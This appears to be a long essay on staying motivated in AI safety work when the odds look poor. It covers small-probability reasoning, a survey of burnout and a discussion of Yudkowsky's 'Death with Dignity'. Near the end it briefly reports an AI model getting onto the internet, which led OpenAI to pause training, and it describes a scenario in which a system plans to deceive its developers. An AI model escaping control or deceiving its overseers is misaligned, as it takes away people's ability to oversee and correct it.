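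Low odds of success do not in themselves make work matter more, contrary to one claim from the forum debates about long odds. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.1001 percent is a much larger proportional improvement than raising it from 51 to 51.0001 percent, but each adds one in a million to the chance, so anyone who cares about the outcome should value them equally. If a given amount of work instead adds a given number of bits, or doublings of the odds, it matters less at low odds. A bit is worth about 170 times as much at 50 percent as at 0.1 percent. Low odds may mean that few people have tried, in which case the easiest improvements may still be available, but then the reason to do the work is that others have neglected it.

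The opposite claim, that doubling a tiny chance is worthless, depends on how tiny the chance is. With 8 billion lives at stake, going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent saves 8 million lives in expectation, while doubling a chance of one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life. Doublings can also build on one another, since nine of them take 0.1 percent to just over 50 percent. The last few add nearly all the percentage points but would be out of reach without the earlier ones. This only strengthens a campaigner's case if more doublings are likely to follow hers.

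Log odds are a poor guide to the final choice between plans, even if they help with motivation. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5 percent chance of success, and another is equally likely to give a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance. The second plan is better because its overall chance is 0.55 percent. Someone who averages the log odds will put its chance at about 0.3 percent and choose the first plan.

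A better argument for working when the odds look terrible is that one's model of the situation may be wrong, and the true odds may be in a range where effort matters more. Suppose a campaigner calculates a 0.1 percent chance of success but thinks there is a one in ten chance that she has misunderstood the politics and the real figure is about 50 percent. Doubling the odds of success (one bit) would then add about 1.8 percentage points to her chance on average, almost all of it from the case in which she was wrong. The argument is sound, but it also changes her estimate. Her overall chance is now about 5 percent, and she should use that figure everywhere, even when a lower one would suit her better.

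She also has to allow for her estimate being too high, since surprises tend to make difficult projects harder. And she can't assume an obstacle away just because the cause would otherwise be lost. If she takes for granted that Congress will act, China will follow and inspectors will catch cheating, she is planning for a world that had a 2.5 percent chance on her earlier figures for an international agreement, and she may neglect work that would have been useful in the other 97.5 percent of cases.

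### Pascal's mugging

Even if the arithmetic is right, spending a year on a 1 in 400,000 chance may seem foolish. Philosophers call this worry Pascal's mugging. In Speyer's version, a mugger claims without evidence that something incredibly bad will happen unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but a large enough harm, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, outweighs five dollars. By this reasoning you should pay, because he can always make the threat big enough.

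Whether working on AI safety resembles a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that your work prevents a catastrophe, as Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but you still shouldn't hand over your wallet, because the chance that the stranger can affect the result is practically zero. A common reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging is that the danger from AI is likely, but this uses the wrong probability. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in the field, when asked for the chance of human extinction within a decade, give ordinary probabilities like 10, 20 or 50 percent. In the invented campaign,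 the probability that matters for the individual's decision is 1 in 400,000, not 20 percent.

Thornley nevertheless thinks an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough, partly because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This isn't much evidence, because millions of other people are just as close and many of them have other aims.

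*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* (Gregory Lewis, 2022) suggests that nobody should invoke Pascal's mugging for chances above one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in every 400,000 flight hours, and most people think airlines are sensible to train pilots for it. Speyer makes a similar point about seatbelts, which he thinks are worth wearing on a short trip even though he puts the chance of a serious crash at around one in a hundred million. These examples show that acting on a small chance isn't absurd in itself. But fastening a seatbelt takes two seconds and a career takes decades, so the examples don't establish whether a campaign is worth the effort.

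The numbers also differ in how well they are supported, since engineers have counted engine failures, whereas the half point in the invented campaign is a guess. A commenter on Lewis's post suggests being suspicious of tiny probabilities that people have more or less made up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On this view, the campaign's figures would be suspect, even though a well-supported chance of one in a trillion would be fine. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a related complaint about estimates of human extinction from AI. Lewis would rather lower a poorly supported number and then use it. This seems right, because a campaigner who refuses to estimate anything still has to decide what to do with her year. If she divides the half point by 100 to be cautious, her share falls from 20,000 lives to 200.

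### Fanaticism and ignoring small chances

It is hard to find a general rule that justifies pilot training but rejects the mugger's offer. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with an example. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a tenth of a percent. Every exchange looks like a good deal. The man accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, because his final ticket had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

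If he was right to accept every exchange, it is right to give up a sure thing for a prize that is almost impossible to win, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. If he should have stopped somewhere, no gain, however large, could make up for a tiny increase in risk at that point, which they call timidity. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

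*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the guaranteed benefit. He admits that this is counterintuitive. In his main example, $2,000 could go to bed nets that are certain to save a life, or to research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. But he argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. For example, jurors are just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

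Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to accept stranger things, such as letting events in ancient Egypt affect which charity is better today. This can happen if there is an upper limit to how good the world's whole history can be. The more happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, the closer we are to the limit, and the less another happy life adds.

A simpler way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any chance below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because most such men ignored that risk. The chance for the invented campaign as a whole, 1 in 4,000, is above this threshold, but the chance for each campaigner, 1 in 400,000, is below it.

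The result depends on how one divides up the action. By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who did so once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being seriously injured. Similarly, the campaigner's year can be divided into 2,000 working hours, each with only a 1 in 800 million chance of making the difference. A threshold is no use without a rule for dividing up actions, and it is hard to see how such a rule could avoid being arbitrary.

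Someone whose chance of success is near 1 in 400,000 can leave these paradoxes unsolved, because the 8 billion people alive today are enough to make her work look valuable. But someone who puts her chance at one in a trillion can justify the work only with stakes far larger than everyone now alive. Speyer argues that her reasoning is then as Pascalian as the mugger's, since appealing to how wonderful the future could be is the same mistake as giving in to an enormous threat.

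### Counting future generations

The larger estimates of the stakes usually depend on counting people who don't exist yet. Thorstad discusses a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more human lives over the next billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

Thorstad objects that humanity only gets those lives if it also survives every other threat of extinction for ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Yet longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

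In another paper, "High Risk, Low Reward", Thorstad disputes the common assumption that a higher risk strengthens the case for reducing it (described in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, 2023). If every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, people who survive this one can expect only about four more, compared with 99 if the risk is 1 percent.

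In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies the same idea to a proposed $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. On one set of assumptions, the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves if the total risk is 1 percent per century, but $7,100 to $20,000 if it is 20 percent. Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

The usual reply is that the risk may be high now and then fall permanently, for instance because humanity spreads to other planets or learns to control dangerous technology. Even a modest chance of this would make the expected future very long. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very low probability to humans surviving a billion years. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside in *Three mistakes*, so his figures don't refute it. But anyone who relies on the far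 future then has to defend a claim about how safe later centuries will be, as well as a claim about AI. The invented campaign mostly avoids this dispute because it counted only people alive now.

### One person's chance or the group's

Buffon's threshold led to different conclusions for the campaign and the campaigner, and people disagree about which should count. Voting raises the same problem. Lewis cites work that estimates the chance of casting the deciding vote at between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the election is. With ten million voters, that is at most one in a million. The vote can still be worth casting for someone who cares about everyone affected. If the better party would benefit 20 million people by $100 each, even a one in ten million chance of deciding the election is worth $200.

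Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If we launch enough of them, one will almost certainly succeed. Someone who dismisses every launch because it probably won't make a difference lets the asteroid hit. Kosonen argues that we plausibly ought to take other people's decisions into account and ask whether the group has a real chance.

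But an individual doesn't control the group. If the other 99 people will campaign whatever she does, her decision only adds or removes her own contribution. Someone who judges actions by their results will find it hard to explain why the whole group's chance of success should matter to that decision.

Much of the disagreement disappears for anyone who multiplies the chance of success by its value. A hundred shares of 1 in 400,000 add up to 1 in 4,000, so the campaign is worth exactly as much as the shares combined. The conflict arises only for people who ignore small chances, and the asteroid example is a good reason not to ignore them. A government or large donor deciding whether to fund the campaign should still use the group's chance. In the comments on Thornley's post, a reader noted that arguments about AI risk are often about what society should do. Thornley agreed that if the risk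 is high, the world or the American government can probably reduce it, but said the assumption that an individual can do so is far too doubtful to leave unstated.

So the group's chance of success can justify having a campaign, but someone thinking of joining needs to know what she would add. Her decision differs from a voter's because all votes count equally, while the value of another campaigner depends on what the campaign lacks. A campaign with many good writers and no lawyer may gain more from one lawyer than from ten more writers. Voting also takes only an hour, so a voter gives up much less than someone who joins a campaign.

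### Comparing it with the best alternative

A campaigner for an AI slowdown gives up whatever else she could have done with the year. Suppose she could instead lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 300,000 by testing AI companies' safeguards. She should then do the testing, even though her share of the campaign would save thousands of lives in expectation. If she also thinks the slowdown has a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm instead of good, her share of the campaign lowers the risk by only 1 in 2 million in expectation, and testing is clearly better.

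This comparison is more reliable than either estimate because some of the errors cancel. If a catastrophe would kill half as many people as she assumed, both options lose half their value and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can still be wrong if she misjudges something that affects only one option, such as the chance that Congress acts or the chance that a company ignores her test results. She should also consider who would do each job if she didn't. If fifty people have applied for the campaign job and nobody has applied to the testing team, taking the campaign job may add very little.

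Kat Woods, who co-founded the AI safety organisation Nonlinear, advises people who feel hopeless about their work to start by rationally assessing how likely it is to help, and to stop if they believe the chance is too low. That is good advice, but the threshold depends on their other options. A chance of 1 in 400,000 is too low for someone who could have 1 in 300,000 elsewhere for the same effort, but it may be high enough for someone whose next best option is 1 in 4 million. If someone's current work is still their best option and they feel hopeless anyway, quitting would not improve their chance of helping, and they have to find out what else is wrong.

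## Finding out why motivation has dropped

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on AI safety, animal welfare and other problems they consider especially important. His team posted an open link on the EA Forum to an anonymous questionnaire about the psychological challenges of such work and what helps. People who had left the work could also take part. Some respondents skipped optional questions or dropped out, so each question received between 60 and 110 answers. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

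Greenberg described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems. Respondents chose their difficulties from a list, and the median respondent chose six. Trouble switching off from work was the most common, at 68 percent, followed by imposter syndrome (the fear that one isn't good enough and got in by mistake) at 60 percent, burnout at 59, guilt at 56 and anxiety or worry at 54. Loneliness was much less common, at 32 percent. Hopelessness and depression, which the questionnaire combined, came to 29 percent, relationship difficulties to 28 and fear of death to 22.

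Fifty-two percent said these difficulties reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, and most were still functioning, though they found it hard.

An invitation to discuss psychological challenges probably attracts people who have them, but people who burned out and left the field are less likely to read the forum, so we can't tell whether 59 percent is too high or too low. The figures also mix several causes, and Greenberg had no comparison group from other occupations. The questionnaire had no option for people whose mental health had improved because of the work. A couple of respondents objected to this, because starting to work on the problem had relieved their hopelessness.

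The sample is also small, at about 80 people according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg. With so few answers, each percentage could easily be ten points off by chance, so the order of imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety means little. But the 30-point gap between burnout and hopelessness is too large to dismiss as chance.

### What counts as burnout

Respondents decided for themselves whether they had experienced burnout, and Greenberg noted that people use the word for anything from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function. The World Health Organization limits the term to exhaustion, detachment or cynicism, and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic, poorly managed stress at work. It classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

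Researchers usually measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. The version for general occupations has 16 statements about work, and people rate how often each applies to them, from never to every day. The answers give separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and professional effectiveness. Researchers don't agree on what score counts as burnout. When Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reviewed studies of burnout among doctors in 2018, they found at least 142 definitions, and estimates of how many doctors were burned out ranged from 0 to about 80 percent. Greenberg's 59 percent could therefore be alarming or ordinary.

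Someone trying to understand her own case will learn more from the separate scores than from the label. If she is exhausted but still cares about the work, her workload is a likely cause. If she has plenty of energy but has become cynical, rest is less likely to help than examining how she feels about the plan or her colleagues. Feeling ineffective is harder to interpret when success is unlikely, because even excellent work on a slowdown may produce no visible result for years.

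Maslach and her colleague Michael Leiter traced burnout to a poor fit between a person and a job in six areas: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. So someone who is neither overworked nor hopeless can still burn out, for example if a director keeps overruling her.

### Lack of hope or too much work

Kat Woods has claimed that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from lack of hope rather than overwork. She bases this on the people she has met, many of whom took weeks or months off and had the same problem when they came back.

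Greenberg's figures count somewhat against her claim. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression had also reported burnout, they would make up only 29 of every 59 people with burnout, slightly less than half. Lack of hope could still explain most of the burnout if many people felt it but didn't report it. Someone who thinks her campaign is doomed but doesn't consider herself depressed may have left the combined "hopelessness or depression" option blank. Hopelessness may also be more common in AI safety than in the other causes.

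But the survey only measured how common each difficulty is, so it can't show which ones caused the others. A campaigner who expects to fail might work longer hours to compensate, lose sleep, and then report burnout, guilt and trouble switching off. Her low odds would be the original cause even if she never chose hopelessness from the list. The 68 percent figure also doesn't show that people are overworked, since someone can leave the office at five and still lie awake thinking about extinction.

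Woods's observation about time off is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2009, Jessica de Bloom and colleagues pooled studies of holidays and found that health and well-being improved a little, but that the benefit soon faded after people returned to work. Someone who goes back to a 60-hour week will probably become exhausted again. The people Woods describes may have been overworked both before and after their break.

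Greenberg suspects that one cause of burnout is neglecting the other things a person values, such as friends. The therapists Rodriguez consulted described people who work flat out, ignore their own needs and eventually crash. Both accounts involve overwork, and fear about AI may be one reason people push themselves so hard.

### The danger or the working conditions

Forum readers who discussed the survey disagreed about whether the danger from AI explains the strain. In an earlier post, *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field had argued that it does, and attributed their problems to AI safety not being an ordinary field. *Knowing too much alone* suggests that people become distressed as the evidence of danger accumulates, while almost nobody around them can listen without dismissing the distress or making it worse. Its writer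 knew of no study on this and reasoned mostly by analogy.

Bene, a commenter from outside the field, thought that this explanation was partly true but also flattering. People may like to think that they are suffering because their work matters so much, when the cause is long hours, perfectionism, competition for status and an uncertain career. Early-career academics have those problems too, so Bene compared their figures with Greenberg's. These are the closest pairs:

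| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Academics | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 49% | PhD students who report a long-hours culture at their university |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% | PhD students with frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% | PhD students with clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Doctoral researchers who were severely lonely during the pandemic |
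| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% | PhD students with clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Considered leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

Bene had an AI model find the academic figures, but the most important ones are accurate. The figure for long hours comes from a 2019 survey of about 6,300 PhD students by the journal *Nature*. In 2020, *Nature* surveyed more than 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their PhD), and 51 percent had indeed considered leaving research over their mental health. The figures of 24 and 17 percent match *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 16 studies of depression and nine of anxiety. The figures for imposter feelings and loneliness are less certain, because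 each comes from a single study of about 200 or 300 people.

Bene also attributed higher figures to the postdoc survey, with 39.3 percent having symptoms of an anxiety disorder and 26.5 percent having symptoms of depression. *Nature* reported a different measure from the survey: 23 percent had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work, and another 26 percent wanted help. The pooled figures are therefore safer to use.

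The comparison is still rough because the two columns measure different things. Worrying about work is much more common than clinically significant anxiety, so we can learn almost nothing about which group is worse off by comparing 54 percent with 17 percent. The closest comparison is with Greenberg's finding that very few people had a clinical disorder, which suggests that PhD students may have the worse mental health.

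The academic figures also vary a lot between studies. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* reports that 57 percent of about 1,200 doctoral students were above the cutoff for moderate-to-severe depression. According to Inside Higher Ed, a 2018 study found that 39 percent of a sample made up mostly of PhD students were in that range, compared with 6 percent of the general population. AI safety can look typical or unusually healthy depending on the study. Both studies do show that many ambitious young researchers are distressed though their work has nothing to do with threats to humanity, so distress in AI safety is not in itself evidence that the danger is causing it.

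Research on academia gives some support to the idea that working conditions matter. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found that depression and anxiety were correlated with longer working hours, imposter thoughts, loneliness and poorer relationships with supervisors. The correlation with hours doesn't show whether long hours made people depressed or depressed people needed longer to finish their work.

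One reader drew the opposite conclusion from Bene's comparison. This reader argued that academics suffer from bad pay, a shortage of permanent posts and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those problems, something else must be causing their distress, and the danger from AI is the obvious candidate. Academics have also known about their field's mental health problems for decades without solving them, so people in AI safety may not have much to learn from them.

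### Short contracts and repeated applications

The reader's argument fails if AI safety work is also insecure, and Bene replied with evidence that much of it is. According to a 2025 estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety, though the true number may be considerably higher. For 2026, people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships, many of which last five months or less. If the average place lasted three months full time, they would equal 500 to 625 year-round jobs. That is a large part of the field, but much less than comparing 2,500 places with 1,100 jobs suggests.

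Getting a place is also hard. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, accepted about 15 percent of applicants around 2024 and 4 to 7 percent more recently. About three quarters of its fellows now continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which in 2024 required an outside grant. In interviews with MATS in late 2025, employers and funders described organisations that would hire only senior people who needed almost no supervision. A newcomer can therefore do well in one temporary position and immediately have to apply for another.

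There is less evidence about what happens to people later. MATS tracked one group for five months after their extension and found three of its 18 members (17 percent) unemployed. Among 647 former fellows of nine programmes, 21.5 percent had done another such fellowship. Bene saw this as a sign that people circulate between temporary posts. Nearly four in five had done only one, although the figure doesn't count those who applied for a second and were rejected. Bene conceded that some fellowships pay well, and added in a later comment that people who switch careers in middle age have less patience for this kind of life and less money to sustain it.

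Bene's evidence counters the claim that AI safety workers have secure jobs, but it doesn't show that insecurity causes their distress, because none of the figures measured distress. Testing this would require comparing people who are equally worried about AI but have different contracts, and nobody in the discussion had such a study. Another commenter pointed out that belief in the high stakes both attracts people to the field and frightens them, so motivation and strain may partly have the same source.

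The danger from AI and the working conditions probably both contribute to the drop in motivation, as Bene accepted. It makes sense to check the working conditions first, because a person can change her hours or job much more easily than she can change the danger.

### Five questions to ask

Someone whose motivation has dropped can start by asking whether they feel hopeless only about AI or about everything. Woods suggests this test and applies it to other moods too, so someone angry with a colleague would check whether they are also angry with everyone else. A person who feels hopeless about most of their plans probably has depression or burnout that is also affecting their view of AI. If only AI seems hopeless, their work or their forecast is a more likely cause.

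People who think that AI may kill everyone within a decade have a reason to feel hopeless about their pension or their grandchildren, so for them the test should use things that will happen soon. Someone who still looks forward to dinner with a friend on Friday is in a different state from someone who has stopped enjoying anything.

It also helps to know whether someone's mood dropped before or after they came to think the work was unlikely to succeed. Woods points out that if they gave AI safety work poor odds for years and were fine, something else has probably changed. Old messages and calendars are better than memory for checking this, because a depressed person may remember having been miserable all along. The order alone doesn't settle the cause. The person may have coped with low odds only while they were sleeping well and had friends at work, in which case losing either could make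 the same odds unbearable.

A break can help her find the cause only if she really rests. Greenberg warns that people who scroll through social media to relax can end up more stressed, and a week of reading AI news is unlikely to be restful either. If a proper break doesn't help at all, overwork alone probably isn't the cause, and depression becomes more likely. If she recovers and then gets worse within days of returning, the cause is probably something at work, such as the number of hours, a difficult manager or a plan she no longer believes in. Noting which task brings the feeling back can help her work out which it is.

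Her motivation may have dropped because her job is insecure. She can write down when her funding ends, how many applications she has made in the past year, and whether her mood dropped around deadlines and rejections. She can also imagine being offered a three-year contract for the same work with the same odds of success. If that would bring enormous relief, and tripling the odds on her present contract would bring much less, insecurity is probably a large part of the problem. People are not very good at predicting their feelings, but a big difference between the two answers is still a clue.

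There is a case for asking last whether the plan itself is bad, although Woods would ask this first. Exhausted and depressed people tend to judge their prospects more harshly, so a researcher may need to redo her estimate of the plan's chances a few weeks later and rely on a colleague's in the meantime. If the colleague also thinks the plan has almost no chance, or that it does harm, the loss of motivation may be a sound judgement about the plan, which rest should not reverse.

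Motivation can drop for more than one reason at once. A campaigner may have both an expiring grant and a bad plan, in which case a new grant would only pay her to continue with the bad plan.

### When to see a clinician

Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm should contact emergency services or a crisis line immediately, without waiting to answer the five questions. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour.

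Low mood or loss of interest in almost everything, on most days for two weeks, is a good reason to see a doctor, even if worry about AI seems to explain it. So is being unable to work or look after oneself, or relying on alcohol or drugs to get through the day. Doctors often begin with the PHQ-9, nine questions about the past two weeks scored from 0 to 27 in total, and usually look further if the score is 10 or more. They can also check for physical causes of exhaustion, such as anaemia, an underactive thyroid or sleep apnoea.

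Milder problems can justify an appointment too. Greenberg's respondents advised newcomers to act on early signs such as poor sleep, waking up stressed or slightly lower motivation, rather than wait until the problems became severe.

Finding the right therapist may take several attempts. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, which analysed 352 responses from people in the effective altruism community, lists difficulty finding useful care among the most common obstacles. Greenberg notes that therapists often treat anxiety by asking patients to weigh the evidence for their fear, which doesn't help someone who has already done so and concluded that the danger is real. A patient can explain this at the first session and ask for help with sleep, guilt or constant worry, without having to convince the therapist that AI is dangerous.

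### A worked example

Suppose a policy analyst called Dana has worked since 2024 on a law that would let a regulator delay AI training. In December 2026 she is avoiding her drafts, sleeping badly and telling friends the effort is pointless. She assumes she has finally accepted how poor the odds are.

She still enjoys singing in a choir and is looking forward to her sister's visit, so she isn't hopeless about everything. Her old messages show that in 2024 she gave the law a 3 percent chance of passing and worked happily. She raised that to 15 percent after the November elections, yet her mood kept getting worse. If low odds were the main cause, she should have felt at least a little better.

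Her motivation may instead have dropped because her funding is insecure. Her grant ends in January, and she began sleeping badly in September, the week a funder rejected her application for a new one. In October she took ten days off, avoided the news and felt well by the fourth day. She felt bad again on the morning she reopened the grant application, before she had read anything about AI policy. When she imagines having a three-year contract, with the work just as unlikely to succeed, she wants to start on the next draft.

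Finally, Dana asks a cheerful colleague to estimate the chance that the law will pass, without seeing her figure. The colleague says 20 percent and thinks drafting it is still the most useful job Dana could do. The most likely cause of her low motivation is therefore insecure funding, with poor sleep making it worse. She asks the funder for a decision date, applies for two permanent jobs doing similar work, and makes an appointment with her doctor because she has slept badly for three months.

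She also writes down what would prove her wrong. If she gets a secure contract and still can't face the drafts six weeks later, she will conclude that job insecurity wasn't the whole explanation and go through the questions again. If she loses interest in the choir too, she will tell her doctor without waiting for the contract.

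## Ways of thinking about long odds

Someone can accept a low estimate, decide that the work is still worth doing, rule out illness and a bad contract as causes, and still find it hard to start work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 post *Death with Dignity* is the best-known attempt to help such people, and it set off a long argument about alternatives. A summary on LessWrong, *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, says that someone discouraged by poor odds can change their psychology, their beliefs about the odds, or their goal. It calls the first option ideal but says that people have rarely managed it, and it warns that the other two are risky.

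### Changing beliefs

The crudest way to change a belief is to decide that the plan will work. Yudkowsky argues against this by imagining someone with a clever plan for saving the world who has heard good arguments that the plan will fail. If the arguments are right, everyone dies anyway, so this person proposes to assume that they are wrong. Yudkowsky calls this an escape from unpleasant thoughts. He also objects that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another fact that would sink the plan, they assume it away too, usually without keeping count. Like the campaigner who took Congress, China and the inspectors for granted, they soon end up planning for a world that is very unlikely to exist. He adds that such plans take money and people away from work that would help in likelier worlds.

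He goes further and claims that in an untested field like alignment, a plan that looks 40 percent likely to work has no real chance. He offers no data for this, and anyone who took it literally would abandon most research. But the milder claim, that first estimates of hard projects tend to be too optimistic, is reasonable.

In her interview with Spencer Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez gives advice that at first sounds like what Yudkowsky forbids. She would be very surprised if there were no chance at all of success, so she thinks separately about worlds where effort can make a difference, worlds where humanity is doomed from the start, and worlds where AI was never a problem. She can't help in the last two. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed worlds, then acts as if she lives in one where effort counts. Greenberg agreed, saying that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident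 and that people don't need high odds to have something worth doing.

Ignoring the scenarios in which effort makes no difference is often a sound way to choose between projects. Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that nothing can prevent a catastrophe, a 20 percent chance that humanity will be fine without any help, and a 10 percent chance that effort matters. If effort matters, plan A would raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and plan B by 1 point. The overall gains are 0.2 and 0.1 points. Plan A is twice as good whether or not she considers the other 90 percent, so she can ignore it and spare herself some distress.

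She can't ignore them when she compares plan A with something she valued in the ordinary way. If another job would raise the overall chance of survival by 0.5 points, she should take it, because plan A is worth only 0.2. Someone who has spent months imagining that effort matters may value plan A at 2 points and turn the better job down. The same mistake can lead her to spend her savings or neglect her health, both of which she will need if things turn out fine.

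A plan may also do harm in the worlds she has stopped thinking about. If plan A would lower the chance of survival by 1 point in the worlds that were going to be fine, it loses 0.2 points overall, which cancels its entire benefit. A slowdown that lets a careless developer take the lead could do this.

The assumption that effort can matter covers many different worlds, including some where Congress does nothing and engineers at one company make the crucial improvement. A campaigner who assumes that Congress will pass her bill is assuming something much narrower, and has probably stopped preparing for the bill's defeat. She can check herself by comparing the odds she gives other people over time. If she gave a federal law a 20 percent chance last month and tells a funder 60 percent today, although no votes or bills have changed, she is pretending that the odds have improved.

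Rodriguez's advice should suit people who think nothing they do could matter. Since most plans fail even in the worlds where effort matters, the advice offers less to someone like Akash's Carol, who already works hard and is miserable because her plan will probably fail.

### Changing the goal

Yudkowsky keeps the same estimate of the odds but redefines success. Someone whose goal is human survival, and who expects extinction, can expect only to fail. He suggests aiming to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measures dignity in bits of log odds of survival, so people can earn it even if the world ends, and he advises them not to invest all their emotion in a reward they probably won't get.

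One of Yudkowsky's examples is Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks. In his scenario, Olah's methods help someone notice that a new system might be planning to deceive its developers. The managers carry on anyway, because the evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind. Yudkowsky still prefers this to a world where nobody looked. The scenario now seems a little too pessimistic about managers, since OpenAI did stop training in September 2026 when one of its models got onto the internet. But OpenAI was reacting to something that had already happened, not to a suspicion about a model's plans, and it resumed after 11 days.

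The example also shows that the goal is ambiguous. Under the formal definition, a warning that managers ignore counts toward the goal only because they might have listened. But Yudkowsky also writes about what would look better on humanity's tombstone, and a heroic gesture can look good there without improving the odds. A campaigner who adopts the goal should stick to the formal definition. A dull week spent working out how inspectors could count chips may do more for the goal than a stirring speech to people who already agree with her.

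Yudkowsky doesn't use dignity to decide how hard to work. He writes that he fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent, burned himself out to some degree, and now tries a little less hard. This fits the arithmetic, since a bit (a doubling of the odds) raises the probability of survival far more when the odds are near even. So his post isn't a call for maximum sacrifice, though he also doesn't want people to accept death quietly, since that wouldn't improve the odds.

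Yudkowsky uses the same idea to argue against rash acts. People who expect extinction may decide that the threat justifies anything, including lies, crime or violence. He answers that these wouldn't save the world. Someone who thinks of robbing a bank to help the poor has to consider the likelihood of getting caught, the damage to trust, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. Campaigners who lied to their supporters about how much hope there was might raise more money, but nobody would have reason to believe them when a real opportunity came.

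One reader objected that anyone who values survival above everything should break an ethical rule for even a 1 in 100,000 improvement in the odds of survival. Another replied that most people judge such small improvements badly and often mistake a harm for a benefit. The reply is convincing because nobody can tell a 50.1 percent chance of doing good from a 49.9 percent chance. Yudkowsky's own argument against breaking the rules is weaker where it depends on his pessimism. He asks why anyone would give up their ethics for a plan that will fail, but a more hopeful reader might answer that their plan won't fail. The damage that breaking rules does to trust is a better reason to keep them, because it applies at any odds.

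### How much of it was a joke

Yudkowsky posted *Death with Dignity* on 1 April. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the questioner to choose what to believe by finding out what is true. Some readers thought he was giving frightened people permission not to believe him, and others thought he might be exaggerating for effect.

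The pessimism was serious. A colleague at MIRI explained in the comments that only the title and that last exchange were jokes, and added that Yudkowsky had endorsed the explanation. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish came to much the same conclusion in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, because he had heard Yudkowsky say basically all the same things on other days of the year.

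It is harder to establish how low Yudkowsky thought the odds were. He wrote of doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", and readers wondered whether he meant one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. His colleague took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, but would have been astonished if the figure were as low as one in a billion. A year earlier, five MIRI researchers had answered the colleague's survey about the risk of an AI catastrophe, with figures from 66 to 98 percent. The least pessimistic of them gave humanity about a one in three chance, and someone with that estimate hardly needs a goal designed for people who think the chance is close to zero. The post tells people to speak plainly, but its joke made the real claim harder to find, and at least one reader reported crying over it.

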